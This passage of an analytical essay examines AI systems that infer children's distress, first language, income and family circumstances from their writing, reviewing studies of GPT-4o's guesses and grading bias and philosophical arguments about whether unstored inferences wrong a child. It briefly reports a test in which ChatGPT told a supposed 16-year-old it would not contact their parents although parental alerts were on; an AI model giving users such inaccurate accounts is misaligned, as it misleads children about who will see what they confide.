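The flagged writing can then leak. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that the Vancouver district mistakenly gave almost 3,500 unredacted student documents to reporters who had requested records. Anyone with the link could have read them without a password.

### Preventing a death

The best argument for inferring danger from a child's writing is that it might save the child's life. Suicide is a leading cause of death among American adolescents, and preventing one is worth an hour of embarrassment. On this view, a system that is usually wrong is still worth having if a sensible adult checks each alert. A counsellor in the Vancouver district told the Associated Press that alerts give her a chance to meet pupils she doesn't yet know.

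The phone studies give this argument some support. Four of the five adolescents who were hospitalized had written more about suicide beforehand, a change that could have been noticed. Bloom and colleagues also found that suicide-related text was most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m., when few services are open and software may be a child's only reader. About 12% of this text was in places such as web searches and notes, where no friend would see it.

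It is much less clear that these systems have saved lives. Companies say that their products have saved thousands of pupils, but the Knight Institute, which is suing over school monitoring, cites Associated Press reporting that no independent research has confirmed this. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare what happens to children with and without monitoring, and Bloom and colleagues call for that kind of evaluation. A flag can save a child only if it reaches someone who can help in time, and an alert that comes three days late may not. A parent is also not always the right person to tell. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and writes that an alert to him would put her in danger.

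### Keeping children candid

The best argument against using software to look for signs of distress in children's writing is that children who know about it will stop writing honestly. The software would then lose the evidence it depends on, and children would have one less place to say what is wrong. A school might count the resulting fall in alerts as a success. Bloom and colleagues warn against treating a reduction in suicide-related language as a reduction in suicide, and they expect some young people to write in code, hold back or move to less monitored places.

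Young people already use coded words to get past social media moderation, which shows that they adapt when they know they are being monitored, though this isn't evidence that they tell adults less. Student journalists in Lawrence argued that the monitoring tool Gaggle would discourage critical reporting about their school, and the district exempted their files. Their prediction was about journalism, but it also assumes that monitoring changes what students write. The district later stopped using Gaggle but brought in another tool to monitor students, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025).

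The keyboard study offers some evidence to the contrary. Its participants had agreed to let an app record their typing, and they still wrote about suicide thousands of times. Some even mentioned the study in their messages. But they were volunteers, and nobody read the text as it came in or contacted a family because of it. Pupils whose writing can get them called to the principal's office have more reason to hold back. To measure how much they hold back, researchers would need to compare what similar children write with and without monitoring.

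Both arguments apply more strongly to some inferences than to others. If a child says outright that they intend to kill themselves, telling someone could help a great deal, and the model has little to guess. Scanning homework for low mood offers much less benefit, because the guesses are unreliable and a tutor can do little with a correct one, yet it gives children the same reason to be guarded.

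Children's candour also depends on whether they can trust a product's statements about who will find out what they write. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although the account had parental alerts switched on. A real teenager who believed this would have good reason not to confide in ChatGPT again if a parent then received an alert.

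## Inferring first language and family background, and the effect on grades

A child's first language can show in the grammar of an essay on any subject, so it is harder to hide than a bad week, which the child can avoid mentioning. Language models also mark and comment on essays, so an inference about a child's background could affect a grade.

Most of the evidence on both points comes from PERSUADE 2.0, a public corpus of 25,996 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduced it as a resource for studying how writing quality varies with the task and the writer. The corpus's makers chose the essays from about 600,000 supplied by eight organisations and states, according to Smith (2025) in *Improving Student Writing Through AI*. Trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6.

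The essays come with records of each pupil's gender, race and grade, along with disability status and whether the pupil was an English language learner. For about 80% of the essays, the records also show whether the pupil qualified for federal assistance, such as free school meals or food aid. Researchers can therefore check a model's guesses against these records, whereas the Reddit study checked GPT-4's guesses against other readers' guesses.

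### GPT-4o's guesses about first language

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) used 5,592 of these essays on six topics. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each writer was male or female and, in a separate session, whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It could answer "uncertain" to either question. They asked five times with different wording and took the majority answer.

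GPT-4o predicted the pupil's gender for only 8% of the essays, about 450, and was right 92% of the time. That accuracy applies to the essays with the plainest cues. The researchers didn't report how many of those pupils had disclosed their gender, for example by writing "as a girl".

It guessed first language much more often, answering for 99% of the essays with an average accuracy of 82%. Always answering "native" would have been right 90% of the time, since 5,031 of the 5,592 pupils were native speakers. Yang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

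| Essay topic | Essays | Non-native writers | GPT-4o's accuracy | Always answering "native" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 875 | 26 | 86.8% | 97.0% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 839 | 60 | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| Cell phones at school | 813 | 32 | 79.4% | 96.1% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 807 | 37 | 75.3% | 95.4% |
| Community service | 760 | 32 | 84.1% | 95.8% |
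| Distance learning | 1,498 | 374 | 86.2% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o beat the baseline only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On the other topics, it called far too many pupils non-native. It made about 115 mistakes on summer projects, but only 26 of the writers on that topic were non-native, so at least 89 of the mistakes were about native speakers.

The paper also reports weighted F1 scores, and some of them are higher than these accuracies allow, so one of the two sets of figures probably contains an error. With either set, always answering "native" does better than GPT-4o on the same five topics. On each of those topics, at least two-thirds of the pupils GPT-4o called non-native were native speakers. On distance learning, by the same arithmetic, more than 60% of the pupils it called non-native were non-native. GPT-4o did get some information about first language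 from the essays, but a platform that acted on its "non-native" guesses in a school with few non-native speakers would be wrong about most of those pupils.

Some of those mistakes may be correct guesses about first language. The "non-native" label probably comes from the corpus's record of English language learners, a category that schools assign. A pupil who grew up speaking Spanish and now writes fluent English could count as "native" under that label. If GPT-4o guessed "non-native" from traces of Spanish in the essay, the study would have marked a correct guess as wrong.

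Race seems even harder to infer from these essays. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays, each set by pupils from one racial group, and asked them to infer the group and write new essays in the same style. The models named the right group for about a third of the usable essays they produced, compared with a fifth for random guessing among five groups. OpenAI trains its models to be inoffensive, which may have made them worse at this task. A small model trained on the corpus's racial labels identified the right group from a single essay about 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always answering "White".

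### Larger scoring errors for pupils it identified

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the essays, using the raters' rubric and three scored examples. Its scores agreed moderately with the raters'. They then used a regression to relate its scoring errors to the pupil's first language and to whether GPT-4o had guessed that language correctly. The coefficients imply these average errors, in points on the six-point scale:

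| Pupil's recorded background | GPT-4o's guess | Average scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 0.29 |
| Native | Non-native or uncertain | 0.46 |
| Non-native | Native or uncertain | 0.37 |
| Non-native | Non-native | 0.71 |

A correct guess was associated with an error 0.16 points smaller for native speakers and 0.34 points larger for non-native speakers. The paper's main result is the difference between these two effects, an interaction coefficient of 0.50.

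The regression doesn't establish that GPT-4o marked non-native pupils down. Some of its fitted average errors for individual topics are below zero, which is impossible if every error counts as a positive number. The errors therefore seem to have a direction, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a positive error means a score that was too high or too low. On a separate measure that ignores direction, among pupils whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Its scores for these non-native pupils were therefore less accurate, but they could have been too high.

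The result also varied by topic. The interaction was positive and statistically significant on three topics, including distance learning, which two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about. It was significantly negative on mandatory extracurricular activities and unclear on the other two. Each topic apart from distance learning had only 26 to 60 non-native writers, so a few unusual essays could change its estimate substantially.

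The guess did not directly cause the scoring error, because GPT-4o guessed and scored in separate sessions, and neither session had access to the other's output. GPT-4o might have made the same latent inference again while scoring, but the study did not measure that.

A simpler explanation is that some essays carry strong marks of a second language, such as missing articles and unusual word order. These would make the writer easy to identify, and could also make the argument harder to follow and the essay harder to score. The table offers some support for this explanation, because GPT-4o also made larger errors on native speakers' essays when it classified the writers as non-native. It was probably responding to something in the text that doesn't depend on the pupil's first language. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4o were biased against any essay that seemed foreign. Distinguishing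 between these explanations would require tests that change one cue at a time.

Studies of adults' essays haven't settled the matter. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Within each proficiency band, an open-weight model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. The bands are broad, so the European-language writers may have been slightly better. Alternatively, the model may have reacted to sentence structure or typical errors in ways the scoring rubric doesn't call for. An earlier study of GPT-4, cited by Yang and colleagues, found no significant difference in scoring bias between first-language groups.

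### Marking the same answer in different styles

An experimenter can avoid real differences in quality by writing one answer and changing its style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with non-native phrasing. They then had two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, mark every version out of 10, and instructed them in the prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English.

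Both models penalised the altered essays anyway. Llama took off an average of 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammatical errors. Qwen took off 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 respectively. In mathematics and programming, they mostly ignored style, even in answers like "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". The only statistically significant penalty outside essays was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

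A model grading an essay has to judge how convincing the argument is, and style can affect that judgement. A tutor that only checks fractions is much less likely to treat children unequally in this way, because it can compare each answer with the correct one.

No child wrote these answers. The researchers also relied on their own judgment that each rewrite preserved the content, which is harder to guarantee for an essay than for an equation, because rewriting a careful argument in slang can make it less precise. The penalty also doesn't show that the models inferred anything about the writer. A model could associate slang with bad essays without inferring who wrote them, and slang lowered grades more than non-native phrasing did. The distinction matters little to a pupil who loses a point and a half, but it affects the remedy, because stopping a model from inferring a child's first language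 wouldn't help if the model was reacting to wording such as the prepositions.

### Telling the model who the pupil is

Other experiments put the pupil's background in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), which The Hechinger Report described, gave four models 600 eighth-grade essays from PERSUADE and asked for comments that would help the pupil revise. It repeated the request with an added sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or a statement that the student was an English language learner.

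When pupils were labelled as English learners, comments contained more words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" and fewer such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument". Pupils labelled "Hispanic" also received more remarks about correct English, though nothing in the prompt suggested that they were still learning it. In one case, GPT-4o suggested that a pupil labelled Hispanic mention family responsibilities as a reason not to do community service.

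Tan and colleagues measured the change by counting the 20 words most typical of feedback to English learners. These made up about 4.9% of the relevant words in comments with no label and about 8.7% with the label. Part of that increase comes from the method, because they chose the 20 words for being more common in the labelled feedback. The list of words is therefore more informative than the number, and it shows the feedback shifting from the pupil's argument to the pupil's grammar.

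The models gave the labelled pupil less help with the argument, even though the essay and its grammatical errors were identical with and without the label. This isn't necessarily bad teaching, since a child who is learning English may need help with verbs. None of these experiments measured whether pupils learned more or less from the altered feedback.

Tan and colleagues also provide the best comparison between telling a model a pupil's background and letting the model infer it. When they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the feedback changed less, and the changes were less consistent. They also knew each pupil's real background, so they could check whether feedback varied with it when other things were equal. The stated labels often had effects about ten times as large as those of pupils' real characteristics. Some effects of the real characteristics were still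 detectable, so inference from the essays may have had a small influence.

Two more studies included the pupil's background in the prompt. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) examined how models choose and write explanations for different pupils, using more than 17,000 explanations at several levels of difficulty. The models' choices varied most with the pupil's income and disability status, and least with gender and race. *Beyond the Score* compared the marks three models gave to 652 pieces of adolescents' writing with and without demographic details. The details changed both the marks and the reasons for them, and the models often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression.

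These results are most relevant to platforms that keep notes. If a tutor guesses "English learner" in September and saves the guess, it will treat it as a fact in October, like the models that Tan and colleagues gave labels to. If its guesses were no more accurate than GPT-4o's on most of the PERSUADE topics, many of the children getting extra advice about verb tenses would be native speakers. A school can avoid these wrong guesses by adding a pupil's official language status to the prompt, but the label would still affect the tutor's responses.

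### Household income

The largest study of income and young people's writing, *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021), analysed about 240,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Each applicant wrote four essays, totalling about 1,400 words. The study used two methods that predate today's chatbots. One groups words that tend to occur together into topics, and the other uses a dictionary to count features such as pronouns, punctuation and words about family.

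The essays' topics explained 16% of the variance in the household income that applicants reported, and the dictionary features explained 13%. Scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, explained less (12%), even though critics have called the SAT a "wealth test".

For one applicant, though, 16% reduces the typical error in guessing their income by only about 8%, compared with guessing the average for everyone. The individual cues were also weak. Applicants who wrote about time management or tutoring groups tended to have lower incomes, while those who wrote about big questions, such as where the particles in one's body came from, tended to have higher incomes. The topic most closely associated with higher income was China. A system that used this topic as a cue would raise its estimate for anyone who wrote about China, whatever their parents earned.

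The applicants were mostly near the end of secondary school and were writing about their own lives to impress a reader, possibly with help. The income analysis excluded 1,911 applicants who reported a household income below $10,000, because the researchers suspected that many of those reports were wrong, so the result may not hold for the poorest families. A current language model might infer more from the same essays, but a tutor would rarely receive 1,400 words of autobiography at once.

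PERSUADE's essays are closer to ordinary schoolwork. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) found that pupils from poorer families, identified by eligibility for federal assistance, scored 0.67 points lower on the six-point scale than pupils from better-off ones. To find out how much of the gap came from style and how much from content, they had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping the argument. They then trained a separate program to predict how the raters would have scored each version.

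About 69% of the gap came from content, meaning the arguments, the evidence and how pupils organised them. Style accounted for 26%, and 5% came from differences in how the two groups' essays were scored. Style's share rose from about a quarter of the gap in grade 6 to more than 40% in grade 11. These shares are accurate only if the rewrites left the arguments intact, which is hard to guarantee.

This matters for judging whether a model marks fairly. If poorer pupils' essays contain weaker arguments on average, perhaps because they have had less practice or worse teaching, a model can give them lower marks without having inferred that they are poor. A gap in average marks is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred pupils' backgrounds and acted on it. The effect of style is more worrying, because poorer pupils lose marks for how they write as well as for what they argue, and an automated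 marker could repeat that pattern or make it worse.

A score gap of 0.67 points is also much too small to identify which pupils are poor, because scores within a group typically vary by about a point around the average. If half the pupils were poor, a system that guessed from the score alone would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The essays contain more information than the score, but none of these studies asked a current language model to guess a PERSUADE pupil's family income. The closest test, by Kwako and Ormerod, found only a weak signal.

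### Younger children and events at home

For younger children, the evidence comes mainly from essays that British eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969, imagining their lives at 25. In *Childhood Aspirations and Adult Outcomes*, Leighton and Merkurieva (2025) sorted the content of 10,506 of these essays into four themes: family, hobbies, career and money. They checked whether a child's background predicted how much of the essay went to each theme.

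The father's social class and the mother's education had little or no relationship with the themes of children's essays, and children in crowded homes wrote only slightly more about careers. The themes differed far more by gender. On average, girls gave about 12 percentage points more of their essays to family than boys did, and about 12 points less to money.

An eleven-year-old's writing may still reveal the family's circumstances. Leighton and Merkurieva corrected the spelling, kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and reduced each essay to four percentages. That was sensible for studying aspirations, but it removed most of the cues that a language model would use. For example, owning a pony and going fishing would both count as hobbies.

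No published study seems to have tested whether a language model can work out from a child's own writing that the parents have separated, that money is short or that a parent works shifts. Children often disclose such things without meaning to, for example by writing "mum is on nights". Other remarks don't quite disclose them, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

Suppose a quarter of the children in a class have separated parents. When they write about their weekend, 30% of those children mention "my dad's house", and so do 1% of the others, perhaps because their father works away. By Bayes' rule, a child who uses the phrase has about a 91% chance of having separated parents. These numbers are invented, but some facts about a family are probably this easy to infer from a child's ordinary words.

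A child's mention of doing homework in a café is weak evidence of poverty. Suppose 30% of a class are poor, and 2% of the poor children and 1% of the others mention it. A mention then raises the probability that a child is poor from 30% to only 46%. A tutor that assumed the child was poor would be wrong more often than right, and it might stop suggesting museum trips or books to buy to a child who does homework in the café because their grandmother runs it.

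## Whether an unstored inference wrongs a child

A tutor that wrongly assumes a child is poor, and so never suggests a museum, harms the child if a visit would have done them good. Harming someone means setting back one of their interests, such as their education or health. Wronging someone means denying them something they have a claim to. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A girl who wins the only scholarship harms the runner-up without wronging anyone. A boy who reads his sister's diary, puts it back and never mentions it has wronged her, even if nothing in her life changes.

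A promise to store nothing mainly protects children from later harms, such as leaks. The diary suggests that a child might have a complaint even if none of those harms happens.

Holder (2020) recounts the best-known inference about a young customer, which had visible consequences. The American retailer Target concluded that a girl was pregnant and estimated her due date so that it could send her coupons when she was about to start buying new things. If Target had immediately discarded the guess, it would be much harder to say whether the company had wronged her.

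One argument that it would have, applied to a child and an AI tutor, goes like this:

1. Others can wrong a person by what they come to know or believe about them, as well as by what they pass on.
2. A model that estimates a trait is relevantly like someone who comes to know or believe that the person has it.
3. A child has a claim that this information not reach the tutor.
4. Nothing justifies overriding the claim.

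If all four statements are true, the inference wrongs the child even if the platform keeps nothing. Five cases help to test the statements, and in each one nobody records the inference.

| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| The attentive teacher | A teacher reads the passage about Tuesdays at nan's and suspects dyslexia |
| The unused guess | A probe could detect "dyslexic" in the model's activity, but the guess has no effect on the reply |
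| The silent change | The tutor infers dyslexia and sets easier work without giving a reason |
| The mistake | The tutor infers dyslexia and treats the child accordingly, but the child needs glasses |
| The danger | The tutor infers from several messages that someone at home is hurting the child |

### Knowing and finding out

In 1975 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nobody violates a person's right to privacy simply by knowing something about them. On this view, a violation lies in how someone found out, for example by spying. Thomson also thought that people can accidentally waive the right to keep something private, for example by leaving a picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it.

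Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. A person who sends an intimate email to the wrong address hasn't given the stranger permission to read it. They apply the same reasoning to inference, using the example of an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research, without realising that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep private. A researcher infers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that the researcher violated Annabel's right to privacy, because she meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

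Suppose Annabel posts nothing, but Sherlock Holmes meets her at a party and deduces the disorder from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept that, on their account, he infringes her right by trying to work it out, even if he tells nobody. Holmes is the closest of their examples to a tutor that stores nothing, since he uses only what Annabel chose to tell him and passes nothing on.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) rejects that conclusion. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals that his kidneys don't work. Tom was entitled to hear about the dialysis and to read a medical textbook. If every step was innocent, Mainz argues, it is hard to see how the inference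 could be a violation. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

Mainz adds that if Holmes violates a right, then merely having a thought can violate someone's rights, which most philosophers deny. On this view, people would also have strange obligations. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that if he sees his neighbour arrive in one, he won't be able to stop himself inferring that the neighbour does too. If the neighbour wants to keep his politics private, Tim would have some obligation to look away when the truck pulls in.

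Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, goes further than Rumbold and Wilson in the other direction. Munch argues that the justification for privacy rights may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about each other's private affairs, so that believing something could itself breach a duty. This argument depends on people having enough direct control over their beliefs, which Munch acknowledges philosophers dispute.

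The argument about the child doesn't need to go that far. The boy who read his sister's diary wronged her by reading it, whether or not knowing its contents also wrongs her. In a later paper, *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch discusses an American surveillance programme that mostly collected people's data without examining it. This seems to be a way of violating someone's right to privacy even if nobody learns anything about them. Munch explains this with an "inquiry account", on which privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry.

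Inquiry is a better basis for the first step of the argument than knowledge. A company that instructs a model to work out whether a pupil is dyslexic is inquiring into the pupil, and it can't defend itself by saying that thoughts are free. It is much less clear that a company is inquiring if its model picks up signs of dyslexia while correcting the pupil's spelling. Mainz would still object that a company entitled to the text may inquire into it as much as it likes. But that defence depends on how the company obtained the text, which is a harder question when the writer is a child.

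### Probabilities and guesses that nobody uses

A tutor's knowledge is rarely as firm as the doctor's knowledge about dialysis. It may only have grounds to think that a child is probably dyslexic, because most children who write in a certain way are. Munch calls privacy about such degrees of confidence "credal privacy", and compares this kind of inference to looking inside someone's safe with an X-ray device. The X-ray provides better evidence, but the usual objections to it also apply to a good statistical inference. One objection is that people may misuse what they find out, and someone who is 95% sure of a secret can misuse it almost as easily as someone who is certain.

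Mainz argues that the X-ray user got the information illegitimately and the statistician didn't. That seems right about some cases, but it doesn't explain why the owner of the safe minds. The owner wanted the contents to stay secret, and a very accurate prediction defeats that purpose too. The comparison is little help with weak guesses. A guess that a child is poor because they do their homework in a café reveals hardly anything about the child.

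*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from such a probability to a decision about a person. A predictive model learns from data about many other people and applies what it learned to the data available about one person. Its output is only a range of possibilities with probabilities attached, so someone who goes from "this child might be dyslexic" to treating the child as dyslexic is betting on one of those possibilities.

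A model's activity can contain information about a child's dyslexia without amounting to a belief about the child. The child's passage contains such information too, and nobody thinks that a sheet of paper believes anything. A person who believes that a child is dyslexic is ready to act on it, perhaps by speaking more slowly or mentioning it to a colleague. Information that has no influence on anything the model does lacks this connection to action, which is what makes belief worth worrying about. The second step of the argument therefore fails for an unused guess, or at least nobody has given a good reason to accept it.

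A guess that had no effect on one reply might still affect the next. The experiments described earlier on models' internal activity found that only some signals changed the output, and a company usually can't tell whether those in its tutor do. Showing that a guess is unused would require testing how the model behaves across many conversations.

Mühlhoff's definition leaves this case open. Under it, someone's predictive privacy is violated if sensitive information about them is predicted from many other people's data, against their will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions affecting anyone's well-being or freedom. Mühlhoff added the condition about decisions to focus on systems with tangible effects, and expressly set aside whether a prediction alone would also be a violation. The definition in the abstract of a later article, *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023),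 doesn't mention decisions. Under that definition, an unused guess might be a violation, if information that a model never puts into words counts as a prediction.

Neither version depends on whether the model has a mind. Mühlhoff attributes the violation to the whole system, including the organisation that runs it, and says it can occur even if nobody learns anything. This approach is sensible for an AI tutor, because when the tutor gives a child different lessons based on a guess, the company has treated the child differently, whether or not the model believed anything.

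Mühlhoff's emphasis on other people's data also affects the question of who is responsible. A ten-year-old who writes that the words keep moving about reveals very little by that sentence alone. The company can infer dyslexia from it only because thousands of other people wrote about dyslexia, most of them with no idea that their words would help classify this child. Asking the child to be more careful would therefore be pointless as well as unfair.

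### Guesses that are false

Suppose the tutor infers dyslexia because a child writes that words move about, but the child actually needs glasses. Many philosophers hold that only true beliefs can reduce someone's privacy. If the child isn't dyslexic, there was no private fact about dyslexia for the tutor to discover. Mainz also finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy.

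*Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* challenges this with examples. In one, an employer opens a worker's letter from a health provider and reads that the worker has Covid-19, but the test result was a false positive. It seems odd that the test's accuracy should decide whether the employer violated the worker's privacy. In another, an intruder reads a letter in which a mother tells her son, falsely, that his father was a convicted murderer. The son could reasonably be angry with the intruder even after learning that the claim was false.

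One of the article's two explanations is that the intruder tried to violate someone's privacy and failed only by luck, much as a thief who finds an empty safe has still attempted a theft. This fits a company that requests a guess about whether a child has dyslexia and gets a wrong answer, but not a model that makes such a guess while doing another task, because in that case nobody was trying to violate the child's privacy.

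The article favors dropping the requirement that the belief be true and requiring only that it be warranted, or perhaps based on some authentic source. Such beliefs can expose people to the same treatment whether they are true or false. Similarly, an employer who rejects an applicant because they think the applicant belongs to a religious minority has discriminated even if the applicant doesn't belong to it.

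This implies, oddly, that an AI tutor's well-supported but false guess could violate a child's privacy, while a wild guess might not, because it has no warrant. Yet the wild guess is more likely to be wrong, and so to lead to unsuitable lessons. The article contrasts invasion of privacy with defamation, which is damaging someone's reputation by spreading falsehoods. People who invade privacy have usually looked into someone's life too thoroughly, while people who defame others have often not checked thoroughly enough. A tutor that treats a short-sighted child as dyslexic has made an error more like defamation, so the child's complaint is mainly about carelessness.

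Mühlhoff's 2021 definition covers the mistake without any of this, because it doesn't require predictions to be accurate. It concerns how the organisation treats someone, which a false guess can change as much as a true one.

A false guess can also reduce a child's privacy later. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* describes an argument by the philosopher Carissa Véliz that people may reveal true things about themselves to correct a rumour, for example by announcing that they are single and celibate. A child who wants the harder exercises back might have to explain that they can't see the screen properly, or that they were tired because their parents had been shouting all night. The child can't correct the guess if they don't know about it, which is likely if the tutor doesn't tell them.

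### What a teacher may notice

Few people would say that the attentive teacher wrongs the child by suspecting dyslexia, even though the teacher remembers the suspicion, possibly for years. If that isn't wrong, then either the language model tutor doesn't wrong the child by making the same inference without storing it, or something other than storage distinguishes the two cases.

The first of Rumbold and Wilson's two reasons to excuse the teacher is that people can't help drawing some conclusions. Anyone who tastes a friend's bad cooking knows at once that the friend didn't spend the summer training as a chef, and nobody can have a duty not to notice. Many of a teacher's inferences are just as involuntary. A model can't choose to overlook a spelling mistake either, but the company that designs the tutor can choose what to ask the model and what to do with the answer.

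This weakens one of Mainz's objections. It is absurd to expect Tim to put his fingers in his ears whenever his neighbour mentions the truck, but not to expect a company to consider what its tutor will be able to work out, and whether it needs to, before putting it in front of a million children. Designers make such decisions routinely, and each decision applies to every user.

The second reason is that privacy rights have limits. Rumbold and Wilson think people need only refrain from finding out or revealing what they have reason to think someone would want to keep private. They therefore see no violation in using tweets to find out who has flu, since flu carries no stigma and the writers were openly discussing their symptoms. By this standard, a tutor may infer that a child finds long division hard, because the child asked for help with it. The same standard may rule out guessing that the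 family is short of money, because a ten-year-old who avoids saying so may have good reason.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more of the difference between the teacher and the tutor. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, each social setting has norms about how personal information should flow, which depend on the type of information, its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms of the transfer. A sign of dyslexia in a child's homework flows appropriately to a teacher, who is expected to notice it and use it to help. With the tutor, the same sign goes to a software company and then to another company that runs the model, and these recipients may be under different terms.

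According to Munch, the philosopher James Rachels argued that someone's health is their doctor's business, and their salary is their employer's, because those relationships entitle the doctor and the employer to know. Munch builds on this, arguing that people who enter a relationship commit themselves to its norms, and that others should respect this commitment. A child who accepts someone as a teacher accepts that the teacher will notice things about them. It is uncertain whether a child has any such relationship with a language model tutor, since it may present itself as a teacher, a friend or a piece of software.

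Under contextual integrity, sharing information with a new recipient can be appropriate. If a school uses an AI tutor under the same rules as a teaching assistant, and tells pupils what the tutor looks for, a guess about reading difficulty could be as appropriate for the tutor as for the assistant. A guess about the family's income would not be, because teaching fractions doesn't depend on it. The third step of the argument is therefore true of some traits and some tutors. It is too broad to say that a child has a claim to keep everything they leave unstated from the tutor, since no teacher could meet that standard.

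### Easier work without a reason

Critics and defenders of a privacy right over inferences come closest to agreeing when a tutor silently simplifies a child's lessons because of a guess about the child. Mainz doesn't think Facebook violates people's privacy by inferring their politics from their friends, but allows that it may use the inference wrongly, for example to manipulate voters. Under Mühlhoff's 2021 definition, the tutor violates the child's predictive privacy if the child doesn't know about the guess and the easier work affects their education. Mainz would call the tutor's use of the guess misuse instead, but the child could have a complaint on either view.

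A tutor that adjusts to a trait it has inferred doesn't always harm the child. Shorter sentences may be what a dyslexic child needs, and it would be silly to require a tutor to announce every adjustment. A tutor that makes the next question easier because the child got the last three wrong is responding to the child's work, and the child can change what the tutor does by getting the next one right.

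If a tutor gives a child an easier question because children who write similarly are often dyslexic, it is responding to other children's work. The child may never get the harder question that would have shown the guess was wrong. They also can't say "I can do harder ones than this" if they don't know that harder ones exist. The experiments with labelled essays suggest that such a guess can substantially affect a pupil's feedback.

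If the child is wronged here, it is mainly because the tutor limits their education for a reason they can't challenge. That complaint would be just as strong if the school had stated the trait in a prompt, so it doesn't depend on an invasion of privacy.

### Signs of danger

The inference that someone at home is hurting a child is about as private as an inference can be, but it is also the one most people would want the tutor to make. Rumbold and Wilson's account allows for this because it distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Infringing a right means going against it, perhaps for a good enough reason, and an infringement is a violation only if it is wrong, all things considered. For example, telling your family that your sister has lost her job infringes her right to privacy, but it may be justified if they could then support her.

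Samaritans Radar shows how badly a well-meant system can handle inferences about people's distress. In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched the app, which scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted people who followed the writer. It did this without telling the writers or asking their permission. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because all the data was public. After an outcry, it took the app offline permanently nine days after launch.

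Rumbold and Wilson conclude that detecting suicidal thoughts in this way would violate people's privacy. Their conclusion doesn't require a tutor to ignore signs that a child is in danger. Radar alerted anyone who had signed up and followed the writer, whether that was a close friend or someone the writer feared. A school can instead alert one trained adult who has a duty to act, and can tell pupils in advance that it does so.

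Some disclosures are also only partly accidental. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a person who leaves a diary about their suicidal thoughts where a loved one might find it, partly hoping it will be found. They think it is unclear whether this person has waived their right to privacy. A child who hints to a tutor about what happens at home may be in the same position. If the child partly wants an adult to notice, a rule against inferring anything the child hasn't said outright would let them down.

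A good reason to override one claim doesn't justify overriding the others. In Rumbold and Wilson's example of a murder investigation, a detective may be justified in learning some details of a suspect's life and sharing them with certain colleagues, but that doesn't entitle the detective to learn everything or tell the whole force. Similarly, a suspicion of abuse may justify telling the adult responsible for safeguarding, and perhaps nobody else. It doesn't justify changing the child's reading level, or collecting guesses about every family in the school in case they prove useful.

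The justification also weakens when the guesses are poor, and many alerts about distress have been false alarms. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the law and ethics of data at Oxford, wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) that data protection law protects inferences less than any other data, although they may now pose the greatest risks to privacy and equal treatment. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to show that a risky inference has an acceptable basis, is relevant to the purpose and is reliable enough. Whatever its merits as law, this is a good moral test of whether anything justifies overriding a child's claim. A guess about danger is plainly relevant but may not be reliable. Guessing household income from a page of fractions would fail the test even if the guess were accurate, because it isn't relevant to the purpose.

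The argument therefore doesn't show that every unstored inference wrongs a child. It is weakest when the information stays inside the model and changes nothing, and much stronger when a company sets out to learn something the child would want to keep private and that teaching doesn't require. This difference has very little to do with how long the company keeps the answer.

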